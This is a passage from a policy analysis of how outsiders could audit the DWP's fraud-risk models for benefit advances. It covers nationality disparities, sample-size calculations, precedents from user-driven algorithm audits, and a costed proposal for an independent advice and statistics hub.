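Making the two groups' wrong referrals equal would also mean catching fewer of the requests that caseworkers now refuse. In the worked example, the model would have to cut its referrals of people who are not UK nationals from 4,540 to about 1,940 to bring the wrong ones down to 1,000. It would then miss up to 1,260 requests that caseworkers now refuse. A claimant who has waited for food money because of a wrong referral may reasonably think the department should accept some of those misses, but statistics can't settle how many.

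### How a gap can arise without nationality as an input

The IMA was satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, but a model can produce the gap in the DWP's table without using nationality. Suppose a model uses only the length of someone's UK records, and refers 10% of people with short records and 1% of people with long ones, whatever their nationality. If 11% of UK nationals and 39% of other claimants have short records, the model will refer about 2% of UK nationals and 4.5% of other claimants.

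Out of 100,000 UK nationals, the model refers 1,990, of whom 1,100 have short records and 890 have long ones. Out of 100,000 others, it refers 4,510, of whom 3,900 have short records and 610 have long ones. The second total is 2.27 times the first, which matches the DWP's ratio, even though the model treats any two people with the same records identically. Nobody outside the DWP can say whether its model uses anything like this, and the IMA may have checked for it. But telling people that a characteristic isn't an input does not answer a complaint about results.

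The DWP's results cover only one protected characteristic, age, because too few high-risk claimants answered its optional equality questions. The department uses those answers only if at least 70% of a group responded, since people who answer may differ from those who don't. It also could not test combinations of characteristics, so some of the age gap might be due to nationality, or the reverse.

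The DWP has also become more cautious about its labels. Computer Weekly reported that the February 2024 analysis treated disability, marital status and nationality as protected characteristics. The 2025 assessment refers instead to reported illness and couples, and says neither can stand in for a protected characteristic. That is fair for couples, who may not be married. But the assessment also says nationality is not a protected characteristic, whereas section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality. An adviser who quotes the 2.27 figure to the department should also cite section 9.

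### How many people would an outsider need?

An outsider could in principle test for the nationality gap with a random sample. The number needed in each group depends on the two referral rates, p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If the referral rates are 2% for UK nationals and 4.54% for others, the tester needs about 765 randomly chosen people in each group. They would expect to find about 15 referrals among the UK nationals and 35 among the others. If the real rates are lower, the sample has to be larger.

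| Assumed rates for UK nationals | Wrong referrals per 100,000, UK nationals | Wrong referrals per 100,000, others | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% referred, 50% of those refused | 1,000 | 2,340 | 765 |
| 2% referred, 12% of those refused | 1,760 | 4,010 | 765 |
| 0.5% referred, 50% of those refused | 250 | 585 | 3,150 |

It is harder to test how the model treats smaller minorities. If a group makes up 3% of applicants, a tester would need a random sample of about 25,500 to include 765 of its members. Since claimants don't know whether the model referred them, even a perfect survey would need the DWP to look up each respondent. The department could more easily publish the count for everyone.

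Comparing correct-referral rates takes far fewer people. On the assumptions above, about 80 randomly chosen referrals in each age group would be enough to tell 29% from 50%. This seems more manageable for advisers, but they do not see a random sample of referrals.

Kate Osamor's 29 constituents show why the way cases reach an adviser matters more than the number of cases. All 29 were Bulgarian, and they came to the MP's office about payments suspended by a different DWP team, which used data matching. Even if half of all claimants in the constituency had been Bulgarian, the chance of 29 random claimants all being Bulgarian would be about 1 in 537 million. But the cases were not a random sample. The office might have helped one family, who told their friends, while claimants of other nationalities went to a law centre or to nobody. The cases were a warning, but they could not show how much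 more often the DWP suspended Bulgarians' payments than other claimants'.

Casework can suggest that a model is biased when it isn't. Suppose a model wrongly refers 1,000 UK nationals and 1,000 people who are not UK nationals, and the two groups are the same size. A charity that works with migrants sees 3% of the wrongly referred UK nationals and 10% of the others, so it has 30 clients who are UK nationals and 100 who are not. Judging by its clients, the model seems to wrongly refer people who are not UK nationals more than three times as often.

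Casework can also hide a real gap. In the worked example, the model wrongly refers 2,340 people who are not UK nationals and 1,000 who are. Suppose that only 2% of the first group look for help, perhaps because they are afraid of the authorities, against 5% of the second. Advisers then see about 47 clients who are not UK nationals and 50 who are, and do not notice the gap. Pooling cases from across the country would not solve the problem, because the two groups would still look about equal with ten times as many clients.

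### What ordinary users have found in other systems

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced that term for the way people notice problems with software in daily life. Drawing on several real cases, the paper argues that even users who know nothing about an algorithm can find harmful behaviour that organised audits miss.

The best-known example of ordinary users testing an algorithm is probably Twitter's photo previews. In 2020 users suspected that the software that cropped tall pictures favoured white faces. They posted images with a Black face at one end and a white face at the other to see which one the preview kept. Twitter's own researchers then ran a larger test and found a 4% difference in favour of white people and an 8% difference in favour of women. The users were right that there was a bias, but people who saw only the most widely shared examples would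 probably have overestimated the racial gap, and measuring it took a systematic test. Twitter later stopped cropping most photos this way.

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) used 17,984 tweets to examine how people divided the work in four user-driven audits. Some posts proposed an explanation and others supplied evidence, while many spread the story, put it in context or took it to someone who could act. Welfare rights advisers already do much the same when they compare cases on a forum and pass them to CPAG. Volunteers can contribute to most of these tasks without statistical training.

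*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that expert auditors may not anticipate harms that appear only when people use a system in a particular setting. An adviser would know, for example, that people who have just left a violent partner often have a new address and no documents, and a statistician might never think to test for that. In the study's interviews, practitioners who involve users in audits reported trouble recruiting suitable people and turning users' reports into changes.

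The evidence from Twitter may not apply well to benefits. Users there could see the result of every test and try again within a minute, but someone who applies for a benefit advance never sees a score and has no harmless way to repeat the test. The method suits payment calculations much better than fraud scores, because claimants can see the results of those calculations.

Outsiders who have tested fraud models have generally needed data from inside the system. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired published an analysis of a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used until 2021 to select welfare recipients for investigation. They had obtained the model and its training data, so they could score invented people and see how each detail changed the result. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. Lighthouse Reports also worked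 on an investigation that found Sweden's system disproportionately targeted marginalised groups, according to Computer Weekly. Specialists did this work, but any adviser could have suggested which details to test in the Rotterdam model.

### Access that would make lay testing possible

The most useful thing the DWP could publish is a table showing how many requests from each group were scored, referred and refused. Anyone could then repeat the worked example with real figures, and a fraudster would learn little from the table. Ben Spencer MP asked for figures of this kind in October 2026, but the answer published by UK Parliament contained none. International Business Times UK reported in November that the DWP is now testing another model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, and results by group would be most valuable before that model goes live. According to the DWP's public record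 of the Advances model, the department retrains it if a fairness assessment identifies disparities, so an adviser who found a disparity in published figures could cite that commitment.

Caseworkers review a control sample of randomly chosen requests alongside the model's referrals. If the DWP published the refusal rates for this sample by nationality, outsiders could begin to explain the 2.27. If caseworkers also refused random requests from people who are not UK nationals more than twice as often, the model would be reflecting that difference. The 2.27 would come from the model itself if caseworkers refused both groups equally often. A 12% correct-referral rate implies a refusal rate of roughly 4% for UK nationals, and at that rate about 370 random reviews in each group should be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

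The DWP says that its control sample combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", and that the model is 2.9 times more effective than this mixture. If the mixture is half and half, that figure can't be right, because the model could be at most twice as effective. Suppose caseworkers refuse 50 out of 100 high-risk requests and none out of 100 low-risk ones. The mixture then has 50 refusals in 200, or 25%, which is half the high-risk rate, and any refusals among the low-risk requests would narrow the gap. The DWP may have weighted the results, or may have meant that it takes the same fraction of each kind, and either would be a reasonable method. Someone with no statistical training could read the existing description and ask which it was.

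If claimants were told why the model had referred them, they could correct problems such as a mismatched address. Advisers could also record the reasons and see which ones recurred among people with good claims. The DWP deliberately doesn't tell the caseworker that a model made the referral, so it would be better to give the reason only after the decision. A refused claimant would still have time to ask for a reconsideration. But an organised gang could collect the reasons too. Broad categories would give away less than the exact inputs, but would also be less useful to the claimant.

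Advisers could invent two claimants who differ in one respect and compare their scores. This test needs no large sample, because a fixed model gives the same answer every time. It would show whether that difference changes the score, but not how many real people it affects. Testers would need a copy of the model that the DWP kept separate from live claims, since making a false claim is an offence, even as a test. The DWP would have a strong case for supervising the tests and limiting their number, because fraudsters would want to run the same ones.

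A tester who changed only an invented claimant's nationality would find no difference in the score if nationality isn't an input, and might wrongly clear the model. Testers would do better to ask advisers to describe the claimants they see, such as a care worker who arrived in the country eight months ago, shares a house with four other people and has had one employer. They could then compare that claimant's score with the score of someone equally honest who has lived on the same street for 20 years.

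## How would such a service be organised and paid for, and how could it fail?

A workable service could keep local advisers as claimants' point of contact and add a small national hub of lawyers and statisticians to pool cases, test the software and publish their findings. Most of the parts already exist in some form. The main things missing are a legal right to see the DWP's data, which only Parliament or the DWP could grant, and enough advisers to notice faults. An eight-person hub might cost about £720,000 a year, which is small compared with what the DWP spends on checking claims. However, the hub would depend on advice centres that are losing staff.

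### Local advisers and a national hub

Local advisers would keep doing benefit checks, reconsiderations and appeals. If an adviser suspected a fault in a system, they would send the hub a short report, with the client's consent. The hub would help with the difficult cases, compare the reports and ask the DWP for figures on everyone the software had scored, including people who never saw an adviser.

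| Job | Closest existing part | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a fault and help the claimant | Local welfare rights advisers | Time, and often any sign that software was involved |
| Compare cases from across the country | CPAG's Early Warning System | Figures on people who never sought advice |
| Back advisers in hard cases | CPAG's advice line and judicial review project | A right to inspect the software |
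| Measure how a whole system behaves | The independent reviewer proposed in 2021 | It does not exist |
| Guarantee claimants some help | Scotland's right to independent advocacy | Cover for Universal Credit |

The hub would have to keep its lawyers and statisticians apart. Solicitors normally have to tell clients anything they know that matters to the case. A statistician who has seen a fraud model in confidence must not reveal its inputs. If one person did both jobs, they would have to break one of those duties. Two organisations would separate the roles most clearly, but two teams with separate files and managers would be cheaper. The statisticians would release their results to the hub's solicitors and the public at the same time.

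### One suspended claim

This case is invented, but apart from the hub it uses procedures that exist today. On 6 March the DWP suspends a warehouse worker's Universal Credit. The DWP has asked for a tenancy agreement, but the worker rents a room in a shared house and the agreement names only a housemate. The worker sends a bank statement and a letter from the housemate, then hears nothing for three weeks.

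On 27 March the worker goes to a local advice centre. The adviser saves a copy of every message in the online journal and asks the DWP to lift the suspension, because its staff guide requires clear evidence and forbids suspensions that would cause hardship. The adviser then spends 15 minutes writing a report for the hub on what the DWP asked for, what the worker sent and how the worker is paying for food.

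A caseworker at the hub finds 11 similar reports from seven advice centres, all about people in shared houses with no tenancy in their own name. The DWP seems to be asking these claimants for a document they cannot have. On 3 April the hub's solicitor sends a letter threatening judicial review and giving the DWP 14 days to reply. On 17 April the DWP restores the payments and pays the arrears.

An ordinary advice service would close the file at this point, but the hub's statisticians ask for counts covering everyone whose payments were suspended after the address check. Suppose the DWP suspended payments to 6,000 people in shared houses in a year and later paid 5,100 of them (85%) in full, compared with 40% of the other people suspended after the same check. Some of the people it never paid will be genuine claimants who gave up, but a gap that wide suggests the check works badly for shared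 houses. If the percentages had been close, the hub would publish that too, and the 11 cases would look more like ordinary mistakes.

The hub gives the DWP 28 days to correct errors in a draft, then publishes its findings with the department's reply. The DWP agrees to accept a housemate's letter as evidence. Six months later the statisticians ask for the same counts again, because a fix can fail, as some claimants whose paydays clashed with their assessment periods found after the Johnson judgment.

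The worker goes six weeks without money and never learns why the system selected their claim. The statisticians may know the reason, but would have had to agree to keep it confidential. Advisers would need to tell clients at the start that they may never learn the reason, and that the hub may find nothing wrong.

### How close the precedents come

CPAG is the closest existing organisation to the hub, since it runs an advice line and the Early Warning System and helps with litigation. It has no right to make the DWP answer its questions, and it has sometimes received wrong answers, as it did about student income. A hub inside CPAG would have advisers' trust from the start. But CPAG also campaigns for higher benefits, so the DWP could dismiss an unfavourable audit as partisan. For the same reason, a finding from CPAG that a model was fair would be unusually persuasive.

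Scotland has gone further in giving claimants a right to help, with the Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018 entitling disabled people to an independent advocate if they need one to deal with the Scottish benefits system. The charity VoiceAbility provides the service free, from the moment someone wants to apply, and helps parents and carers of disabled children too. Claimants can ask the benefits agency to refer them to an advocate. Those who would rather manage alone can get a self-advocacy toolkit, according to VoiceAbility's *Support to access benefits in Scotland*.

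An advocate helps someone understand the process and put their own case, while a welfare rights adviser also works out whether the law is on the claimant's side. The Scottish right to an advocate covers only benefits that the Scottish agency runs, so a claimant in Dundee whose Universal Credit stops has no more right to one than a claimant in England.

The contract report *VoiceAbility Scotland Quarterly Report* (Westwood, 2024) lists Social Security Scotland as the commissioning authority, so the agency that makes the decisions also chooses and monitors the advocates. A hub should avoid this weakness. The Act makes it hard for the agency to end the service, but a provider that expects to bid again might hesitate to criticise the agency.

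The same Act also created the Scottish Commission on Social Security, a small, separate public body that looks at the system as a whole. According to its *Annual report 2025 2026* (2026), it provides independent, expert scrutiny. It mainly reviews draft regulations and does not audit software, but Scotland has already separated help for individuals from scrutiny of the system, much as the hub would separate its solicitors from its statisticians.

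The Timms Review proposed advocates for Personal Independence Payment in England and Wales, but the government immediately accepted only two of its recommendations, on fast-track claims and fewer award reviews. It has promised to respond to the rest in the coming weeks and to publish a White Paper in the new year, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026).

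JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council proposed something closer to the hub's statistical half. Their working party had asked the DWP about several recurring problems with mandatory reconsideration that CPAG had identified. The DWP replied that none of them should be happening and offered to look into specific examples, but it did not accept that its quality checks were missing a pattern. Those checks have three tiers, covering errors in individual decisions, the effectiveness of processes and the reduction of losses.

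The working party concluded that somebody outside the department had to look for repeated errors. It noted that Ofsted inspects schools and the Care Quality Commission inspects health services, but the only outside body overseeing the DWP's work is the National Audit Office, which looks at spending. It recommended a permanent statutory reviewer or regulator to report on the standard of benefit decisions and monitor automated decision-making. JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council also wanted the DWP to publish its systems' inputs and, at the very least, the criteria they use.

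Five years later no such post exists. The government has appointed independent reviewers before, for disability assessments, but those jobs were temporary and the last review was in 2017. The independent person who will review the DWP's new bank-account power has a much narrower job.

A reviewer with statutory access could do most of the statistical work in the shared-house case, but would lack the 11 reports that prompted it. Although the DWP's data would show thousands of suspensions after address checks, nobody would know to separate out shared houses unless an adviser had met the people living in them.

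### Legal aid and advice funding

Parliament cut legal aid for benefits advice in England and Wales in 2013, and it had not recovered five years later. The number of benefits advice cases opened by providers fell from 135,751 in 2008–09 to 443 in 2017–18, although it had already fallen by about 40% before the cut. Spending on benefits cases was £20.4 million lower in 2016–17 than in 2010–11.

Legal aid still covers judicial review, discrimination claims and appeals to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law. The warehouse worker might get legal aid to challenge the suspension in the High Court, subject to tests of income and the strength of the case. Legal aid would not pay for the adviser who first read the journal and wrote to the DWP, although that letter might make the court case unnecessary. JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council recommended restoring legal aid for early benefits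 advice.

The government shows little sign of doing so. MPs on the justice select committee called the government's response to their criticism of legal aid "highly disappointing", according to Legal Futures' *MPs “deeply concerned” by government’s approach to legal aid* (2026). On 19 November the committee proposed a national legal service, modelled on the NHS 111 phone line, to refer people to sources of help and measure what local services can handle. The Justice Committee's *Committee calls on MoJ to establish an ‘NHS 111’ style national legal service* (2026) describes the present funding as a patchwork of legal aid, council contracts, charitable grants, unpaid work and short-term government programmes. Young and Bates found that local NHS bodies also pay for advice in some areas but not others.

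*Staff shortages undermine access to life-saving free, independent advice* (2025), by AdviceUK, which represents about 700 independent advice centres, reported that demand in 2024–25 was 40% above the average for 2018–22. AdviceUK measured demand by cases opened on its own case management software, so the figure leaves out people whom centres turned away, and would also rise if more centres adopted the software.

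In a 2024 survey of members, 88% of organisations reported major difficulties in recruiting or keeping staff, and only one in ten felt extremely confident of having the resources to operate beyond the next year. In the 2025 survey, which covered 114 centres, the average centre needed three more advisers and had lost three staff or volunteers in a year. The centres under the most pressure may have been more likely to respond, or too busy to respond.

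Benefits are the largest area of these centres' work (AdviceUK, 2026), and around 60% of them give benefits advice (AdviceUK, *Advice services must help shape PIP reforms*, 2026). A service can also close for lack of money, as Citizens Advice Barnet's welfare benefits service in north London did in the winter of 2025–26. Weeks later, *Vulnerable residents lose lifeline* (Davaud, 2026) reported that two more Citizens Advice Barnet services would close or halve their capacity.

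AdviceUK, which is campaigning for more money, argues that £1 spent on free specialist advice saves about £2.70 in wider public costs. The savings are split between the NHS, courts and councils, so no single budget holder gets the full £2.70 back, which helps to explain why the argument has not produced stable funding. The charity has also asked the government to require councils to support advice services, according to Legal Futures' *Overstretched advice agencies “likely to cut services”*.

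### A rough budget for the hub

The salaries below are round guesses for a charity outside central London, not figures from a pay survey.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Director | One at £65,000 | £65,000 |
| Solicitors | Two at £52,000 | £104,000 |
| Statisticians | Two at £52,000 | £104,000 |
| Caseworkers | Two at £38,000 | £76,000 |
| Administrator | One at £32,000 | £32,000 |
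| Pensions and employer's national insurance | 25% of salaries | £95,250 |
| Office, insurance and secure computing | 20% of all staff costs | £95,250 |
| Payments to local centres | 1,000 reports at £50 each | £50,000 |
| Outside experts and court costs | Fixed reserve | £100,000 |
| **Total** | | **£721,500** |

The reserve is the least certain item. Losing one judicial review and having to pay the DWP's costs could use up most of the £100,000. The budget also leaves out the DWP's own costs in preparing data and supervising tests. With one solicitor and one statistician, the total would be £565,500, but the work would stop whenever either was ill or left.

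The hub's annual cost would be about 0.6% of what the DWP spent on Targeted Case Reviews, which averaged about £119 million a year over three years. Someone missing the carer element at the 2020 rate loses £1,956 a year. If the hub got the DWP to correct that fault a year earlier than it otherwise would, the gain to just 369 carers would equal the hub's annual cost, although the Treasury would count that gain as spending.

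The hub's budget could instead employ 15 advisers, each on £32,000 and costing about £48,000 a year with the same additions. Linda Maguire of VoiceAbility had helped about 350 people in roughly 18 months, or about 233 a year. At that rate, 15 advisers would help about 3,500 people a year. By comparison, a hub that published one cautious report a year and changed nothing would be a poor use of the money.

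Filling the front-line gap would cost far more than the hub. If each of AdviceUK's 700 members were three advisers short, they would need 2,100 more in total, at about £101 million a year. That would pay for advice on debt, housing and every other subject as well as benefits, but a funder who wanted the whole design to work would still have to budget tens of millions of pounds.

### Who pays, and what they might not want to hear

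Councils fund much of the advice people get and also run benefits. In England more than 3.6 million people receive Council Tax Support, which reduces council tax for people on low incomes. Councils also distribute about £1 billion a year in crisis and housing payments (Bennett and Meers, 2025, *Devolving digitalisation*). Each council has its own procedures and software, which researchers have rarely studied.

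A council gains when its advisers win residents money from the DWP. Highland Council reported in *Council Funded Advice services assist 25,000 customers* (2026) that the advice it funds had helped 25,000 people and brought in more than £30.3 million. That is about £1,200 each, but there was no comparison group to show what people would have received without the advice. But a resident who wins more Council Tax Support costs the council money.

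Suppose a council buys a tool that scores Council Tax Support applications for fraud risk. A local charity notices that the tool keeps flagging carers, but its council grant is up for renewal in March. The charity's manager could decide that the evidence needs another few months, even if nobody at the council makes a threat. Councils also run Housing Benefit, so the same problem arises when they check claims flagged by the DWP's scoring tool.

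Some council advisers challenge their own employers, so the conflict of interest doesn't make the service unworkable. Grants lasting several years and a clause protecting the right to publish would help. Advisers could also send reports about council systems straight to the hub, which should take no council money. Two statisticians could not examine the schemes of 317 English councils, but they might start with suppliers whose software many councils use.

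The DWP would be a bad main funder for the hub for the same reason. Parliament could set the budget directly, as it does for the National Audit Office. The hub could also use sources the Justice Committee suggested for legal need in general, which were recovered criminal assets, interest on the money lawyers hold for clients, and dormant client balances. The committee warned that these could not make up for inadequate core funding. Charities could pay for a pilot, as the Legal Education Foundation did for York Law School's research, but a single freedom of information dispute can last nearly as long as a two-year grant.

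A formally independent check can still depend on the people it examines. The DWP pays companies to assess disabled claimants and has a team that audits random samples of their reports. Its contracts describe that team as external to the companies, but Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026) reported that the team's health professionals were on secondment from the same companies for up to two years. The article drew on a March 2021 report by the government's internal auditors, which the DWP released only after the Information Commission ordered it to. The companies also received the audit results and could challenge them.

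The DWP had a practical reason to borrow assessors from the companies, because few other people know what a good report looks like. The disclosure does not prove that they were lenient, but an auditor who expects to return to a company next year has a reason not to fail too many of its reports. Disability News Service says the disclosure casts huge doubt on years of audits, and the DWP could settle that by asking outsiders to re-mark a sample of the old reports. The internal auditors described the secondments in their report and still called the system of control "adequate and effective".

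The hub would also be tempted to borrow staff from the DWP or its suppliers, because many of the people who understand benefit software work there. It should hire them outright where it can. If it must borrow someone, that person should not test anything their employer built or runs, and the hub should make the secondment public.

### Advisers' own use of AI

AI tools could give advisers more time, but they are also changing the work that reaches them. In CPAG's webinar *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector* on 10 June 2026, the charity's AI coordinator, Frances Liddell, told advisers that AI use in the sector had doubled in a year. Liddell said they could use it to transcribe interviews, summarise cases and do research, but raised the risks of insecure client data, inaccurate advice, and the loss of human judgement and trust when the stakes are high.

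Clients use the tools too. Baljit Badesha, director of Nucleus Legal Advice, told the webinar that clients send long ChatGPT emails that put every possible point in the most favourable light. Many concern immigration, which Nucleus no longer covers, but staff still have to read them and work out who can help. Other clients arrive already set on a debt relief order, a way of writing off debts, without realising that it could affect their tenancy.

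These effects can largely cancel out. Suppose an AI tool saves an adviser 15 minutes on each of 20 cases a week, or five hours in total. If the adviser also receives ten long AI-written enquiries that week, and each takes an extra 20 minutes to sort, they use up three hours and 20 minutes of the time saved.

A Citizens Advice group has built an AI tool called Caddy to support its advisers. Stanford Law School reports that trainees needed more guidance while experienced supervisors were in short supply, so clients waited longer. A tool like this helps most if supervisors can check its answers faster than they can write their own. Similarly, research on debt advice described in Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) concluded that services could not switch on self-service AI without strong safeguards.

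AI tools can now answer many questions about the regulations well. Advisers will probably find it harder to get the facts right, because a client who doesn't know that a partner's departure matters won't type it in. Lindsey Poole, director of the Advice Services Alliance, which runs a quality standard for the sector, suggested that advice centres might need to talk to communities about which questions to ask.

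The hub would look for similarities between cases, but a tool that drafts reports might create false ones by filling gaps in an interview with whatever usually happens. Advisers should therefore attach the DWP's original messages, with the client's details removed, and the hub should count only what those messages support. Advisers should also keep client records out of public chatbots, particularly when the DWP suspects the client of fraud.

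The hub could use AI to group thousands of reports and write code for its statistics. If a tool ranked the reports for urgency, staff should also read a random sample of the ones it ranked low. The DWP reviews a random control sample for its Advances model, and a body that checks such models should do at least as much.

### Ways it could fail

Most people whom a system treats badly never see an adviser. They would be counted in the hub's statistics and would benefit from a correction to the software, but neither would help someone whose money had just stopped. The DWP could add the number of an independent advice service to every suspension notice. The Risk Review Team suspended about 8,300 claims a month in its early period. If a fifth of those claimants had called, the service would have needed about 85 advisers working at Maguire's rate. The DWP says it now suspends fewer claims, but without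 enough staff to answer the calls, claimants would still be left waiting.

Winning individual cases may also leave the system unchanged. The DWP can concede every strong case before a judge rules, and the solicitor has to accept if that is best for the client. The hub could keep the file open and publish the pattern anyway, but it could not make the DWP act on it. The government can already ignore the advice of its expert committee on social security, so the hub would need something slightly stronger, such as a legal duty on the DWP to publish a reasoned reply within 60 days. That would not guarantee a correction, but it would give MPs and judges a written position to test.

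I think the most serious problem is that advisers are overstretched. A 15-minute report is easy to postpone when people are waiting to be seen. Paying £50 per report would help a little, but it couldn't produce reports from a centre that has closed. The hub would receive no cases from places without advisers, so a map of its evidence could show the fewest faults where people had the least help. The hub should publish the number of reports beside the number of advisers in each area, and ask the DWP for figures on areas that send none.

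A weak audit could do more harm than no audit, because the DWP could quote it against claimants. Suppose the DWP gave the hub only 200 randomly chosen requests for advances from each nationality group, when about 765 are needed to detect a gap like the one in the DWP's 2025 figures. If the real referral rates were 2% and 4.54%, the hub would miss the difference about seven times in ten. The DWP could then truthfully say that independent statisticians had found no significant evidence of bias. The hub should have three possible verdicts: a fault, no fault in a test capable of finding one, and not enough access to tell. It should also be free to withdraw and say why.

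The cheapest improvement might be for the DWP to get more decisions right first time. JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council thought so too, and urged the DWP to study why claimants win their appeals. The DWP told them that tribunals' decision notices often lacked enough detail. The two bodies replied that notices in disability cases give the points awarded for each activity, so the department could see which activities its assessors kept getting wrong. In September 2026 the Timms Review also proposed stronger arrangements for learning from reconsiderations and appeals.

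This is a strong argument against paying for 2,100 more advisers indefinitely, but a weak one against a hub that costs less than 1% of one checking programme. The DWP believed its quality checks were working when the working party found recurring errors, so someone else would have to check whether its decisions had improved. The DWP also cannot learn about wrongly referred claims from appeals, because nobody can appeal against a referral. But if the DWP did make fewer mistakes, advice centres would need fewer extra staff to correct them.
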